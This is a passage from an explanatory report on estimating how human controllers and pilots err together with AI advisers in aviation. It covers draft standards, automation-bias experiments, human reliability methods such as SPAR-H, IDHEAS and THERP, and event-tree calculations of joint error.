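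EASA's rules are still a proposal. EASA drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act, and they cover systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing it jointly under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, still listed it as a draft in autumn 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December, previously June.

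SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on an earlier draft of the standard, gives the scope of the first issue. That issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and only models that do not change in use. On aircraft, it stops at assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure could have "major" effects, with corresponding limits for air traffic systems. It also excludes human factors, which the working group is covering in a separate report. Modelling a human-AI team will therefore require more than this standard, even after it is published.

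The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are compatible if "correct" means the model meets its requirements. Pai's sign detector could miss 1 image in 10 and still be correct in this sense. The analyst should therefore look for the error rate in the requirements and test results, and check which conditions the tests covered.

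### Generative models and updates

Errors are harder to count for generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because developers often configure them to vary their answers. The same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time, so Pai's sum must use an error probability for each input instead of marking it right or wrong.

Suppose a cockpit assistant answers 1,000 test questions and gets 10 wrong. It might always fail on those 10 questions, or it might have a 1% chance of failing on any question. In the first case, it will make a run of errors if one of those questions keeps coming up during a flight. In the second, its errors will be isolated. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by asking each question many times.

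They also have to decide what counts as an error. If an answer contains five statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of such answers will contain a mistake. Some of those mistakes will be harmless, and pilots may disagree about which option was best. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which limits what testing can show. The first issue of ED-324 will not help much, because it covers supervised learning and developers train large language models mostly by other methods.

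Updating an AI can change how often it is wrong. Adelard says that developers of systems that learn continuously in service would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. Developers can instead retrain a model offline, test it and release it as a new version, but the old error rate may not apply to the new version. In the runway example, suppose retraining halves the error rate in ordinary traffic to 0.2% but raises it in strong wind from 3% to 5%. The average would barely change, from 1.00% to 0.98%, although errors in strong wind would be two-thirds more common.

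Frequent updates also leave little time to collect evidence. If the adviser runs for 300 hours a month and has 0.03 episodes an hour, the airport can expect about 9 episodes before a monthly update. If it observes 9, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.014 to 0.057 an hour, a fourfold range. The airport would have to restart the count after the update unless the developer could show that the update had not affected these errors.

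## Estimating how people respond to AI advice

Wrong advice does no harm until somebody acts on it. The earlier runway calculations assumed that a controller accepts wrong advice 1 time in 10, a figure invented for the example. An analyst who wants to replace it with evidence has to estimate two probabilities:

- **Following wrong advice:** of the occasions when the AI is wrong, the share on which the person does what it recommends.
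- **Rejecting correct advice:** of the occasions when the AI is right, the share on which the person does something worse.

Researchers often call following bad advice misuse and rejecting good advice disuse, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Measuring either requires a comparison with people who have no AI, because someone who follows bad advice might have made the same mistake alone.

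### The automation-bias experiments

Research on these errors in aviation grew out of the computerised cockpits of the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term "automation bias" for relying on automated cues instead of actively looking for information. They had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that gave them chances to make omission errors, which are missing a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, which are following a wrong instruction from the automation.

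*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed counts from an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and pressing a button at each waypoint on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

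On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although they could have checked each one elsewhere on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of these.

The aid still improved their overall results. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it failed about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for those without it. Looking only at the 65% would make the aid seem dangerous to an airport, but the overall total doesn't show the new kind of error.

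Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average, or 54%. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, although the rate should have fallen to about 29% if the two members of a pair had caught errors independently. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help either. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

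The participants were students earning course credit, and the second member of each pair had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for airline crews. The finding about pairs is more useful as a reason not to give a second controller full credit as a separate barrier without evidence.

### Professional pilots and a crowded airport

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the crew has to choose another airport. The pilots were in four groups of eight. The first group had a table of airport data and no AI. The second had the table and AI recommendations. The third had no recommendations, but the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. The fourth had both the recommendations and the highlighting.

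In one scenario, the system recommended Hanover without accounting for air traffic, and Hanover was running out of capacity. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without considering traffic. Six of the eight pilots with only recommendations did so, compared with four of eight with only highlights, three of eight with both, and one of eight without AI.

With groups this small, a risk model needs ranges instead of single values. Six out of eight is compatible with a true rate of 41% to 93%, and one out of eight with 2% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues found a statistically significant increase for recommendations alone, but not for the other two systems. In practice, the harm would have been limited because air traffic control would have told the crew about the congestion.

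The highlights affected pilots even when the system made no recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots without AI hardly mentioned the wet runways, but many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they thought the runways were safe. One pilot said the red marking was why they had looked at Hanover. An analyst who counts only explicit recommendations as AI advice would miss this effect.

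In another scenario, a passenger needed urgent medical care and the AI favoured Casablanca. All 24 pilots with some form of AI chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight without it, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Even 100% agreement with the AI is not evidence of over-reliance if nearly everyone would have made the same choice without it.

### A chatbot's advice on flaps

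The evidence on chatbots in cockpits is more dramatic but even more limited. *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 experiment by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, asked 23 volunteer pilots, most of them private pilots, to fly a small aircraft out of a mountain airport in a simulator. The weather was very hot and the aircraft was at its maximum weight, so it could barely climb. Eleven pilots could question a chatbot that was based on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and had access to the aircraft manuals. The others had LISA, a system that drew on past accidents and gave short warnings unprompted.

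In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed and the only correct response was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the chatbot did so, but 80% of those with LISA did. In the second scenario, the engine worked. Nine of the eleven pilots who had the chatbot no longer used it. The other two asked it about the flaps and got the wrong setting for that aircraft, which contributed to their crashes.

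Both pilots who received wrong advice followed it, but with only two cases, the true rate of following wrong advice could plausibly be as low as about one in three. The wrong setting was also the one most pilots would have expected from their training aircraft. Seven of the eleven pilots with the chatbot failed the second scenario, and at least five of those seven had not asked it anything. The chatbot may have removed a doubt that would have kept the two who asked from failing, but the experiment cannot show how often that happens.

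In tests of LISA, one new pilot deliberately ignored its warnings and later blamed the system for not preventing the accident. All the pilots with LISA completed the second scenario.

### Rejecting correct advice

Experiments on over-reliance often do not report how often people reject good advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured responses to both good and bad advice, although with students in a simulated ship. An aid recommended turning left or right to avoid another vessel, and its advice was correct in 28 of 32 cases (87.5%). The students followed 75.3% of the correct advice and 56.6% of the wrong advice.

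If every rejection of correct advice led to a worse turn, the students and the aid together would go wrong in

0.875 × 0.247 + 0.125 × 0.566 = 0.216 + 0.071 = 0.287,

or 29% of cases. The aid alone would be wrong in only 12.5%. About three-quarters of the team's errors would be wrongful overrides.

People may reject advice because it conflicts with a rule they know. Ships normally turn right to pass behind another vessel. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment in which students complied 89% of the time when the aid recommended a right turn, but only 63% when it recommended a left turn. A controller might similarly resist a correct runway sequence because it breaks a local habit.

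The closest result from air traffic control comes from novices in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, who missed 6.6% of conflicts between aircraft even though their display showed the conflicts and was always right. Some may have distrusted the display, but they also had only ten seconds to respond, so 6.6% is best treated as an upper limit on how often they rejected its advice in that task. The ISA trials used qualified controllers but did not test how they respond to wrong advice.

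Asking users how much they trust a system does not fill this gap. Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much students trusted the aid and how often they followed it. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an autumn 2025 trial in which 21 commercial pilots used AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The researchers asked, among other things, how much information pilots need to trust the AI and how it affects their workload, which are useful questions for design.

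### What changes the rates

Reliability has the clearest effect. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments on automated alarms and found that people more often accepted alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms were correct, and cross-checked more when the automation performed worse. This is sensible, but people may be less likely to catch each AI error when errors are rarer.

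Most experiments therefore probably understate over-reliance on a very reliable system. Skitka's students met 12 failures in 67 minutes. A controller whose AI adviser makes a serious error once a month has far less practice at catching errors and less reason to look for them. Analysts can't read the over-reliance rate for such a system directly from an experiment with a 94% reliable aid, and must use judgement to extend the trend to 99.99%. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports on a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. The researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, which would at least give analysts over-reliance rates at several levels of performance.

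Evidence on workload is mixed. The conflict display cut novices' rated workload from 4.56 to 1.53 out of 10, while Skitka's aid did not make the task feel easier or improve performance with the joystick. In Schuler's own experiments, participants searched images for threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted some loss of accuracy in the search to give more attention to the tracking. If controllers make the same trade, over-reliance will rise in heavy traffic, even among those who know the AI makes mistakes.

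The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In Zhang and colleagues' urgent medical scenario, pilots tended to check only the nearest airport. Recommendations alone did not make them faster, apparently because they had to verify the advice first. Pilots who had also used the system earlier in the flight decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was only weakly significant. The over-reliance on Hanover occurred when pilots were in no hurry. But that scenario was also the only one designed around a factor the system had overlooked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of the flaw.

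Studies of explanations have conflicting results too. Pharmer and colleagues told students in advance which factors the aid considered, including the collision rules, and found better compliance and safer manoeuvres than in the earlier experiment. In a further experiment they displayed the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which brought no benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which confidence ratings helped people rely on AI appropriately, and others in which explanations encouraged blind trust. The accuracy of the ratings may be one reason for the difference, since a system can give a high confidence rating to a wrong recommendation. An analyst should not reduce an error probability just because the AI gives explanations.

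Contrary to their expectations, Pharmer and colleagues found that students depended less on the aid when a collision problem was hard. The aid made more mistakes on hard problems, so students lost trust in it. People may therefore be most likely to reject advice on the problems where they most need help.

### A multiplier method: SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis offers ways to turn such evidence into probabilities, but Jafarli and Al-Douri point out in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* that few of its methods come from aviation. Data are scarce in every industry. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this scarcity and continued dependence on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

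SPAR-H, developed for the US nuclear regulator, is one of the simplest methods. The analyst starts with a base error probability of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis or 1 in 1,000 for an action, then rates eight performance-shaping factors, including available time, stress, complexity and display quality. Each rating has a value by which the analyst multiplies the base probability.

Suppose the AI has underestimated an arrival's speed and recommends letting a departure go first. The controller has to recognise that the gap is too short. This is a diagnosis task, so the base error probability is 0.01. Traffic is heavy, and the analyst rates stress as high (×2) and the task as moderately complex (×2). Without AI, the controller's error probability would be 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

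SPAR-H has no factor for AI advice, but the analyst can treat the advice as part of the display. Correct advice might count as a "good" display (×0.5). For wrong advice, the closest rating is "misleading" (×50). Multiplying everything together would then give 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

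error probability = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of all the multipliers. Here M is 200, and the result is 2 / 2.99 = 0.67.

| Advice | Display rating | Controller's error probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nominal (×1) | 0.04 |
| Correct | Good (×0.5) | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Poor (×10) | 0.29 |
| Wrong | Misleading (×50) | 0.67 |

The 0.67 is close to the 65% in Skitka's first experiment only by coincidence, because SPAR-H's values come largely from earlier nuclear methods, not from data on people using AI. The ratings are the analyst's judgement. One analyst might choose "misleading" because the advice is false, while another might choose "poor" because the controller can still look out of the window and see how fast the aircraft is approaching.

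The choice between "misleading" and "poor" could decide whether the airport should use the adviser. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 time in 20 in these situations. Without AI, the controller's error probability is 0.04. With the "misleading" rating, the average rises to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.053, while with the "poor" rating it falls to 0.033. A simulator test with wrong advice would be a much sounder basis for the decision than either rating.

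EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, introduced a multiplier method for controllers in 2007, called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). It builds on an older method, HEART. The analyst chooses a generic task with a base probability, then adjusts it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = base × [(maximum effect − 1) × share of the effect + 1].

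Suppose, using invented values, that the base error probability is 0.02 and misleading information could make errors up to 20 times as likely. An analyst who judges that half of this effect applies gets 0.02 × (19 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.21. CARA's generic tasks fit a control tower better than a nuclear diagnosis does, but an analyst still has to judge how much of the effect applies, and the maximum effect would need evidence from controllers who had received wrong AI advice.

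### A cognitive method: IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, divides thinking and acting into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates a failure probability for each relevant function instead of adjusting one overall figure, and separately estimates the chance that the person runs out of time.

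For the same wrong sequence, the controller could fail to notice that the order has changed, misjudge the gap, or recognise the problem and still defer to the AI. Suppose the probabilities are 0.05 for detection, 0.30 for understanding and 0.02 for decision-making, with a 0.10 chance of running out of time. The controller avoids the error only if none of these happens, so the error probability is

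1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.41.

The numbers are again invented, but the calculation shows how much each improvement would help. Making the new sequence impossible to miss would remove the detection failure but lower the total only to 0.38. An independent speed reading that halved the chance of misjudging the gap would lower it to 0.29. SPAR-H's single display factor cannot distinguish between these improvements.

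AI advice can affect several functions at once. A changed sequence can go unnoticed, a false arrival time can impair understanding, and trust in the AI can influence the decision. IDHEAS-ECA already includes the reliability of information as a factor, which gives an analyst a starting point. The regulator compiled human error data from several fields to support the method's values, and relied on experts where data were missing. The analyst still has to judge which published condition is most like wrong advice from a usually reliable AI.

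*HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, a personal website about nuclear control rooms, recommends adding AI-specific failure modes to the teamwork function, since that function already models interaction between crew members. This may put the error in the wrong place, because the teamwork function in IDHEAS-ECA mainly concerns coordination between separate teams. A controller who misjudges a gap because an AI "teammate" gave a false arrival time has made an error of understanding, not teamwork. The website describes all the values in its examples as illustrative and notes that no empirical data on AI in nuclear operations existed as of April 2026.

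### Phoenix and the crew of flight 302

In a 2026 paper for the PSAM 18 conference, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied a third approach, Phoenix, to the Ethiopian Airlines crash described earlier. Phoenix traces an error through several layers. The top layer is a tree of the tasks the crew has to complete. The next layer lists the ways the crew could fail at each task, grouped into gathering information, deciding and acting. The third layer covers the psychological mechanisms behind those failures, such as poor attention, and the last covers the conditions that cause them, such as stress or lack of training. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, connects the lower layers.

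For flight 302, the tree followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and had five tasks: hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the autothrottle, move the cutout switches and trim the aircraft by hand. Jafarli and Al-Douri identified eight human failure events, made up of 13 failures of seven kinds. Nine of the 13 were failures of action, three of decision and one of gathering information. Some were failures the crew had made, and others were failures that could have happened.

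They found, for example, that the crew did not respond to the shaking control column and left the autothrottle on. The resulting speed put so much force on the stabiliser that the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel. They also classed the first officer's remark that the wheel was not working as a wrong diagnosis, and switching the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS for the last time, as an incorrect operation.

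In the calculation for holding the control column, the base probability of operating it incorrectly was 0.00029. High stress and reduced attention nearly tripled it to 0.0008. The manual trim task had the highest error probability of the five tasks.

The base probabilities and multipliers come from Levine's (2025) doctoral thesis on nuclear power, *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*. Levine combined data from nuclear training simulators with psychological research and expert knowledge, and compared the results with operating experience at German nuclear plants. Some values still depend on older methods. For instance, the probabilities of high task load come from simulator data, but Levine used a SPAR-H multiplier for normal task load.

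Applying these numbers to a cockpit is therefore a judgement, however good the nuclear data are. Jafarli and Al-Douri chose which conditions applied after reading the accident reports, so they already knew what the crew had done. They find it reasonable that holding the column and moving the cutout switches had the lowest error probabilities, because the crew succeeded at both. But one success at a task is compatible with almost any low error probability. The tree also starts from the checklist, which makes it easy to class a departure from it as a crew error even when the crew physically could not turn the wheel.

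This version of Phoenix does not yet include AI advice, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave failure modes for AI systems to future work. But Phoenix already includes some human failures that could represent over-reliance on AI. One on Levine's list is "data discounted", which would fit a controller who sees that an arrival is fast but believes the AI's estimate instead. Another is "decide to stop data collection", which would fit a controller who reads the recommendation and doesn't look any further. An analyst could add wrong advice as a cause of both, but would need new data to estimate how strong the effect is.

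### Should "AI reliability" be a multiplier?

The easiest way to include AI in any of these methods would be to add another performance-shaping factor called "AI reliability", with a lower multiplier for a better system. This would let analysts keep their existing method and update the factor when the AI improves. It also fits Schuler's results, which confirm that reliability changes how people behave.

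The trouble is that it changes the two probabilities in opposite directions. People tend to reject less correct advice from a more reliable system, but they also accept more of its wrong advice. In this invented example, two advisers each make 10,000 recommendations:

| | Adviser A, right 95% of the time | Adviser B, right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 100 |
| Controller follows wrong advice | 30%, or 150 errors | 60%, or 60 errors |
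| Controller rejects correct advice | 4%, or 380 errors | 1%, or 99 errors |
| Total errors | 530 (5.3%) | 159 (1.6%) |

Adviser B is clearly better, and a multiplier of 0.3 for its higher reliability would reproduce the fall in the controller's error probability from 5.3% to 1.6%. But the 1.6% is an average over good and bad advice. If a stuck wind sensor makes all of B's recommendations wrong for an hour, the error probability during that hour is 60%, almost 40 times the average. A model that uses 1.6% throughout would greatly underestimate the danger of a run of errors.

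Applying the multiplier only to the acceptance of wrong advice would be worse. If the analyst assumed that B's reliability halved A's 30% acceptance rate, the model would predict 15 joint errors instead of 60. It would also count the benefit of reliability twice, because the number of wrong recommendations has already fallen from 500 to 100.

The earlier runway example avoids both problems by using separate multipliers for correct and wrong advice. Analysts can still adjust each multiplier for reliability, in opposite directions. The relevant figure is the reliability that controllers have experienced or believe the aid has, which may differ from the developer's figure. Skitka's students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones.

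## Calculating the probability of joint error

An analyst can use an event tree to combine the AI's error probability, p, with the two response probabilities described earlier, f for following wrong advice and r for overriding right advice. The tree has four branches because the AI is right or wrong, and in either case the person follows the advice or overrides it. All three probabilities must describe the same set of situations.

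In the simplest version, overriding wrong advice always leads to a right decision, and overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one. Both assumptions hold if there are only two options, such as clearing a departure or holding it.

### The four-branch tree

This example uses four invented numbers for the AI runway adviser at a busier airport. Without the AI, a controller would wrongly clear the departure in 5% of the gaps that are too short. The AI gives wrong advice in 1% of these gaps. The controller follows wrong advice 40% of the time and overrides right advice 0.2% of the time. The students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong advice more often than the 40% assumed here.

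| AI advice | Controller | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.98802 | Departure waits |
| Right | Overrides | 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198 | Wrongful override |
| Wrong | Follows | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00400 | Joint error |
| Wrong | Overrides | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.00600 | Departure waits |

The team's error probability is the sum of the two bad branches:

team error = p·f + (1 − p)·r = 0.00400 + 0.00198 ≈ 0.006.

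In 10,000 short gaps, there would be about 40 joint errors and 20 wrongful overrides, or 60 bad clearances in total.

Multiplying the separate error rates of the AI and the controller, as if they were independent barriers, underestimates the number of bad clearances by a factor of about 12. It gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 bad clearances. The 5% rate applies to controllers who have seen no advice, but these controllers have just read a recommendation to clear the departure. Multiplying also leaves out the 20 wrongful overrides.

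The team is still far better than the controller alone, who would make 500 bad clearances. But a less accurate AI that people trust more could make things worse. If p is 0.1 and f is 0.6, the team's error probability is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.062,

compared with 0.05 without AI. Multiplying the separate rates would give 0.005 and make this adviser look like a tenfold improvement.

If h is the error probability without AI, the adviser helps as long as p is less than (h − r)/(f − r). This break-even point is about 12% if controllers follow 40% of wrong advice, and 8% if they follow 60%.

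*PSA Integration*, a page on a personal website about nuclear risk assessment, sets out the same four branches. It suggests using pessimistic values when there are no data and checking whether the AI still helps. For example, the airport could triple the AI's error rate to 3%, double f to 0.8 and raise r fivefold to 0.01. Team error would then be 0.034, still below 0.05. This test is useful as long as the true values are no worse than the assumed ones.

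If there are more than two options, a controller who rejects a bad landing sequence may choose another bad one. The analyst can add a term for this. If it happened in 10% of the cases where the controller overrode wrong advice, it would add 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0006, bringing the total to 0.0066.

### The limit on what better AI can do

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had already used the formula for specialists who look for cancer in breast X-rays with a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. The designers intended specialists to examine each X-ray before looking at the marks. If every specialist did so, the specialist and computer together would overlook a suspicious area only when both missed it. But Strigini and colleagues could not assume that specialists followed this procedure, or that the marks did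 not affect how they searched. They therefore used separate human error probabilities for when the computer succeeded and when it failed.

They also rearranged the formula:

team error = r + p·(f − r).

The difference f − r indicates how strongly the person's success depends on the AI's. Under the formula, the error probability would still be r even with a perfect AI. At the runway, 20 of the 60 bad clearances would remain, and only a change in the controllers' behaviour could prevent them.

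The calculation can also show whether human overrides reduce errors overall. In the 10,000 short gaps, the controller corrects 60 pieces of wrong advice and wrongly overrides 20 pieces of correct advice. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.3% and the controller behaved as before, the controller would correct 18 errors and introduce 20, so the team would do slightly worse than the AI alone. In practice, a more reliable AI would probably change the controller's behaviour too, and Strigini and colleagues warn that their formula gives good predictions only for small changes in the AI.

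An average error rate can also lead developers to improve the wrong part of the AI. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures for patients who have cancer:

| Cases | Share of cases | Computer misses | Specialist misses if the computer fails | Specialist misses if the computer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

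Together, a specialist and the computer miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the computer's misses on easy cases by a factor of ten would lower its overall miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, but the team would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases would lower the computer's miss rate only to 6.7%, but the team's would fall to 17.1%. Specialists do almost as well on easy cases without the computer's help, so they gain little when it improves on those cases.

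### When the same cases are hard for both

A person and an AI can make errors together even if neither sees the other's answer. Suppose 90% of short gaps are easy to judge and 10% are hard, perhaps because the arriving aircraft is changing speed:

| Gaps | Share | AI error | Human error without AI | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.091 | 0.41 | 0.03731 |
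| All | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0037 |

The average error rates are the same as before, 1% for the AI and 5% for the controller. Within each row, the errors are independent and the analyst can multiply. But over all gaps, both are wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.03731 ≈ 0.0037,

which is more than seven times the 0.0005 that comes from multiplying the averages. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far the two error rates rise and fall together from case to case:

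probability that both are wrong = average AI error × average human error + covariance.

Here the covariance is 0.0032, so it accounts for most of the result.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the AI had an error rate of 0.011 in easy gaps and only 0.001 in hard ones, perhaps because it measured speed changes better than a controller could. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but the probability that it and the controller were both wrong would be 0.00014. Two equally accurate AI systems can therefore differ by a factor of 27 in how often they and the same controller are both wrong.

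This result comes from research on backup software. Engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams for the same task would fail independently. In the best-known test, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Even so, groups of three that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

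Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that separately written programs will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others for every team. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the mathematics to teams that use different methods. Each method can have its own hard cases, so the covariance can be negative, and the programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody could currently justify assuming this for a real system. An airport would therefore have to measure a negative covariance before relying on it in a risk assessment.

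Shared difficulty also affects how an analyst should average f. Suppose controllers follow wrong advice 10% of the time in easy gaps and 43% of the time in hard ones. If a test spread wrong advice evenly over normal traffic, they would follow 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 13% of it. But 91% of the AI's real errors occur in hard gaps, so in service they would follow about 40%. An analyst who used the 13% figure would predict 13 joint errors in 10,000 gaps instead of 40.

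### Separating difficulty from influence

In the example where the controller and the AI did not see each other's answers, the controller was wrong in 37% of the cases where the AI was wrong. That is close to the 40% in the four-branch tree, although here the advice had no influence. A high f therefore does not prove over-reliance. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about f − r, which can be large just because a set of cases includes both easy and hard ones.

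One way to separate the two causes is to record people's judgement before they see the advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies that did this. In the largest, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips, first alone and then with the help of a real AI tool. The published counts cover 10,580 diagnoses:

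| Result | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist wrong at first | 2,449 | 23.1% |
| AI wrong (p) | 2,865 | 27.1% |
| Both wrong | 1,371 | 13.0% |
| Final decision wrong | 2,090 | 19.8% |
| Final decision wrong when the AI was wrong (f) | 1,666 of 2,865 | 58% |
| Final decision wrong when the AI was right (r) | 424 of 7,715 | 5.5% |

If the endoscopists' errors in their first judgements had been independent of the AI's errors, both would have been wrong in 6.3% of cases. Both were actually wrong twice as often, and the AI's advice could not have caused this because the endoscopists had not yet seen it.

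The 58% is also less alarming than it looks, because in 1,126 of those 1,666 wrong decisions the endoscopist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 540, the endoscopist changed a right answer to a wrong one. These are 36% of the 1,494 cases where the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The counts from the other six studies also show that people and AI were both wrong more often than multiplying their separate error rates would predict. The excess was slight for X-rays of the spine, but for inflammation of the small bowel they were both wrong 2.4 times as often as predicted. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, so part of this pattern may reflect how researchers chose its errors. If a controller has no time to form a judgement before the advice appears, the analyst would need a comparison group without AI.

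### Dependence formulas: THERP and IDHEAS-DEP

Human reliability analysts have long had to estimate how one person's error affects the next person's. The usual formulas come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). The analyst starts with the probability N that the later action would fail by itself, then chooses one of five levels of dependence. For the runway, N is 0.05, and the AI's wrong advice can stand in for the earlier human error:

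| Dependence | Formula | Controller fails to correct the AI | Joint error (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.19 | 0.0019 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.53 | 0.0053 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |

The assumed f of 0.4 falls between moderate and high. An analyst who chose "moderate" would predict about half of the joint errors, and one who chose "high" would predict a third too many. The formulas do prevent extreme optimism, because they set a minimum failure probability of 1 in 2 for high dependence and 1 in 20 for low dependence, even if a controller never made this error alone.

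The formulas are simple, but their constants were set when there was little evidence to support them. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) revisit the constants for pairs of human actions. An airport would need similar experiments with AI advice before it could use the dependence levels as more than a rough check.

Under the US nuclear regulator's newer method, analysts explain why one failure would affect another. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, list five relationships to check: the two actions involve the same function or system, happen close together in time, involve the same people, take place in the same location, or use the same procedure. If none applies, the actions are independent. Dependence is complete if an ambiguous procedure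 is likely to cause the first failure, the second action uses the same procedure, and there is no chance to recover in between. An equivalent case for the runway adviser would be a false radar speed that feeds both the AI and the controller's display while fog hides the aircraft.

For cases in between, the analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action and gives each effect a probability. A quick version of the calculation is

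dependent error probability = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …,

where each d is the probability for one effect. With invented values, the AI's false arrival time might mislead the controller with probability 0.25, and a late change in the advice might leave too little time with probability 0.15. The result is

1 − 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.39.

Under the guidance, time has a negligible effect if people have at least four times as long as they need. Showing the advice earlier could therefore remove the last factor and reduce the result to 0.29. THERP's single level of dependence would not show how much this change could help.

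IDHEAS-DEP was designed for pairs of human failures, and one of its rules works badly for AI. Kichline and colleagues note that current practice gives no credit for an earlier success, so a successful first action does not lower the chance of failure in the second. That is cautious in a nuclear plant. But if the airport gave no credit for right advice, the controller's error probability would stay at 0.05 whenever the AI was right, and the total would be

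0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.054.

The adviser would appear to do slight harm, even though it prevents almost nine in ten bad clearances in the original example. Any adviser would fail this test if f were higher than the error rate without AI, no matter how rarely the adviser was wrong.

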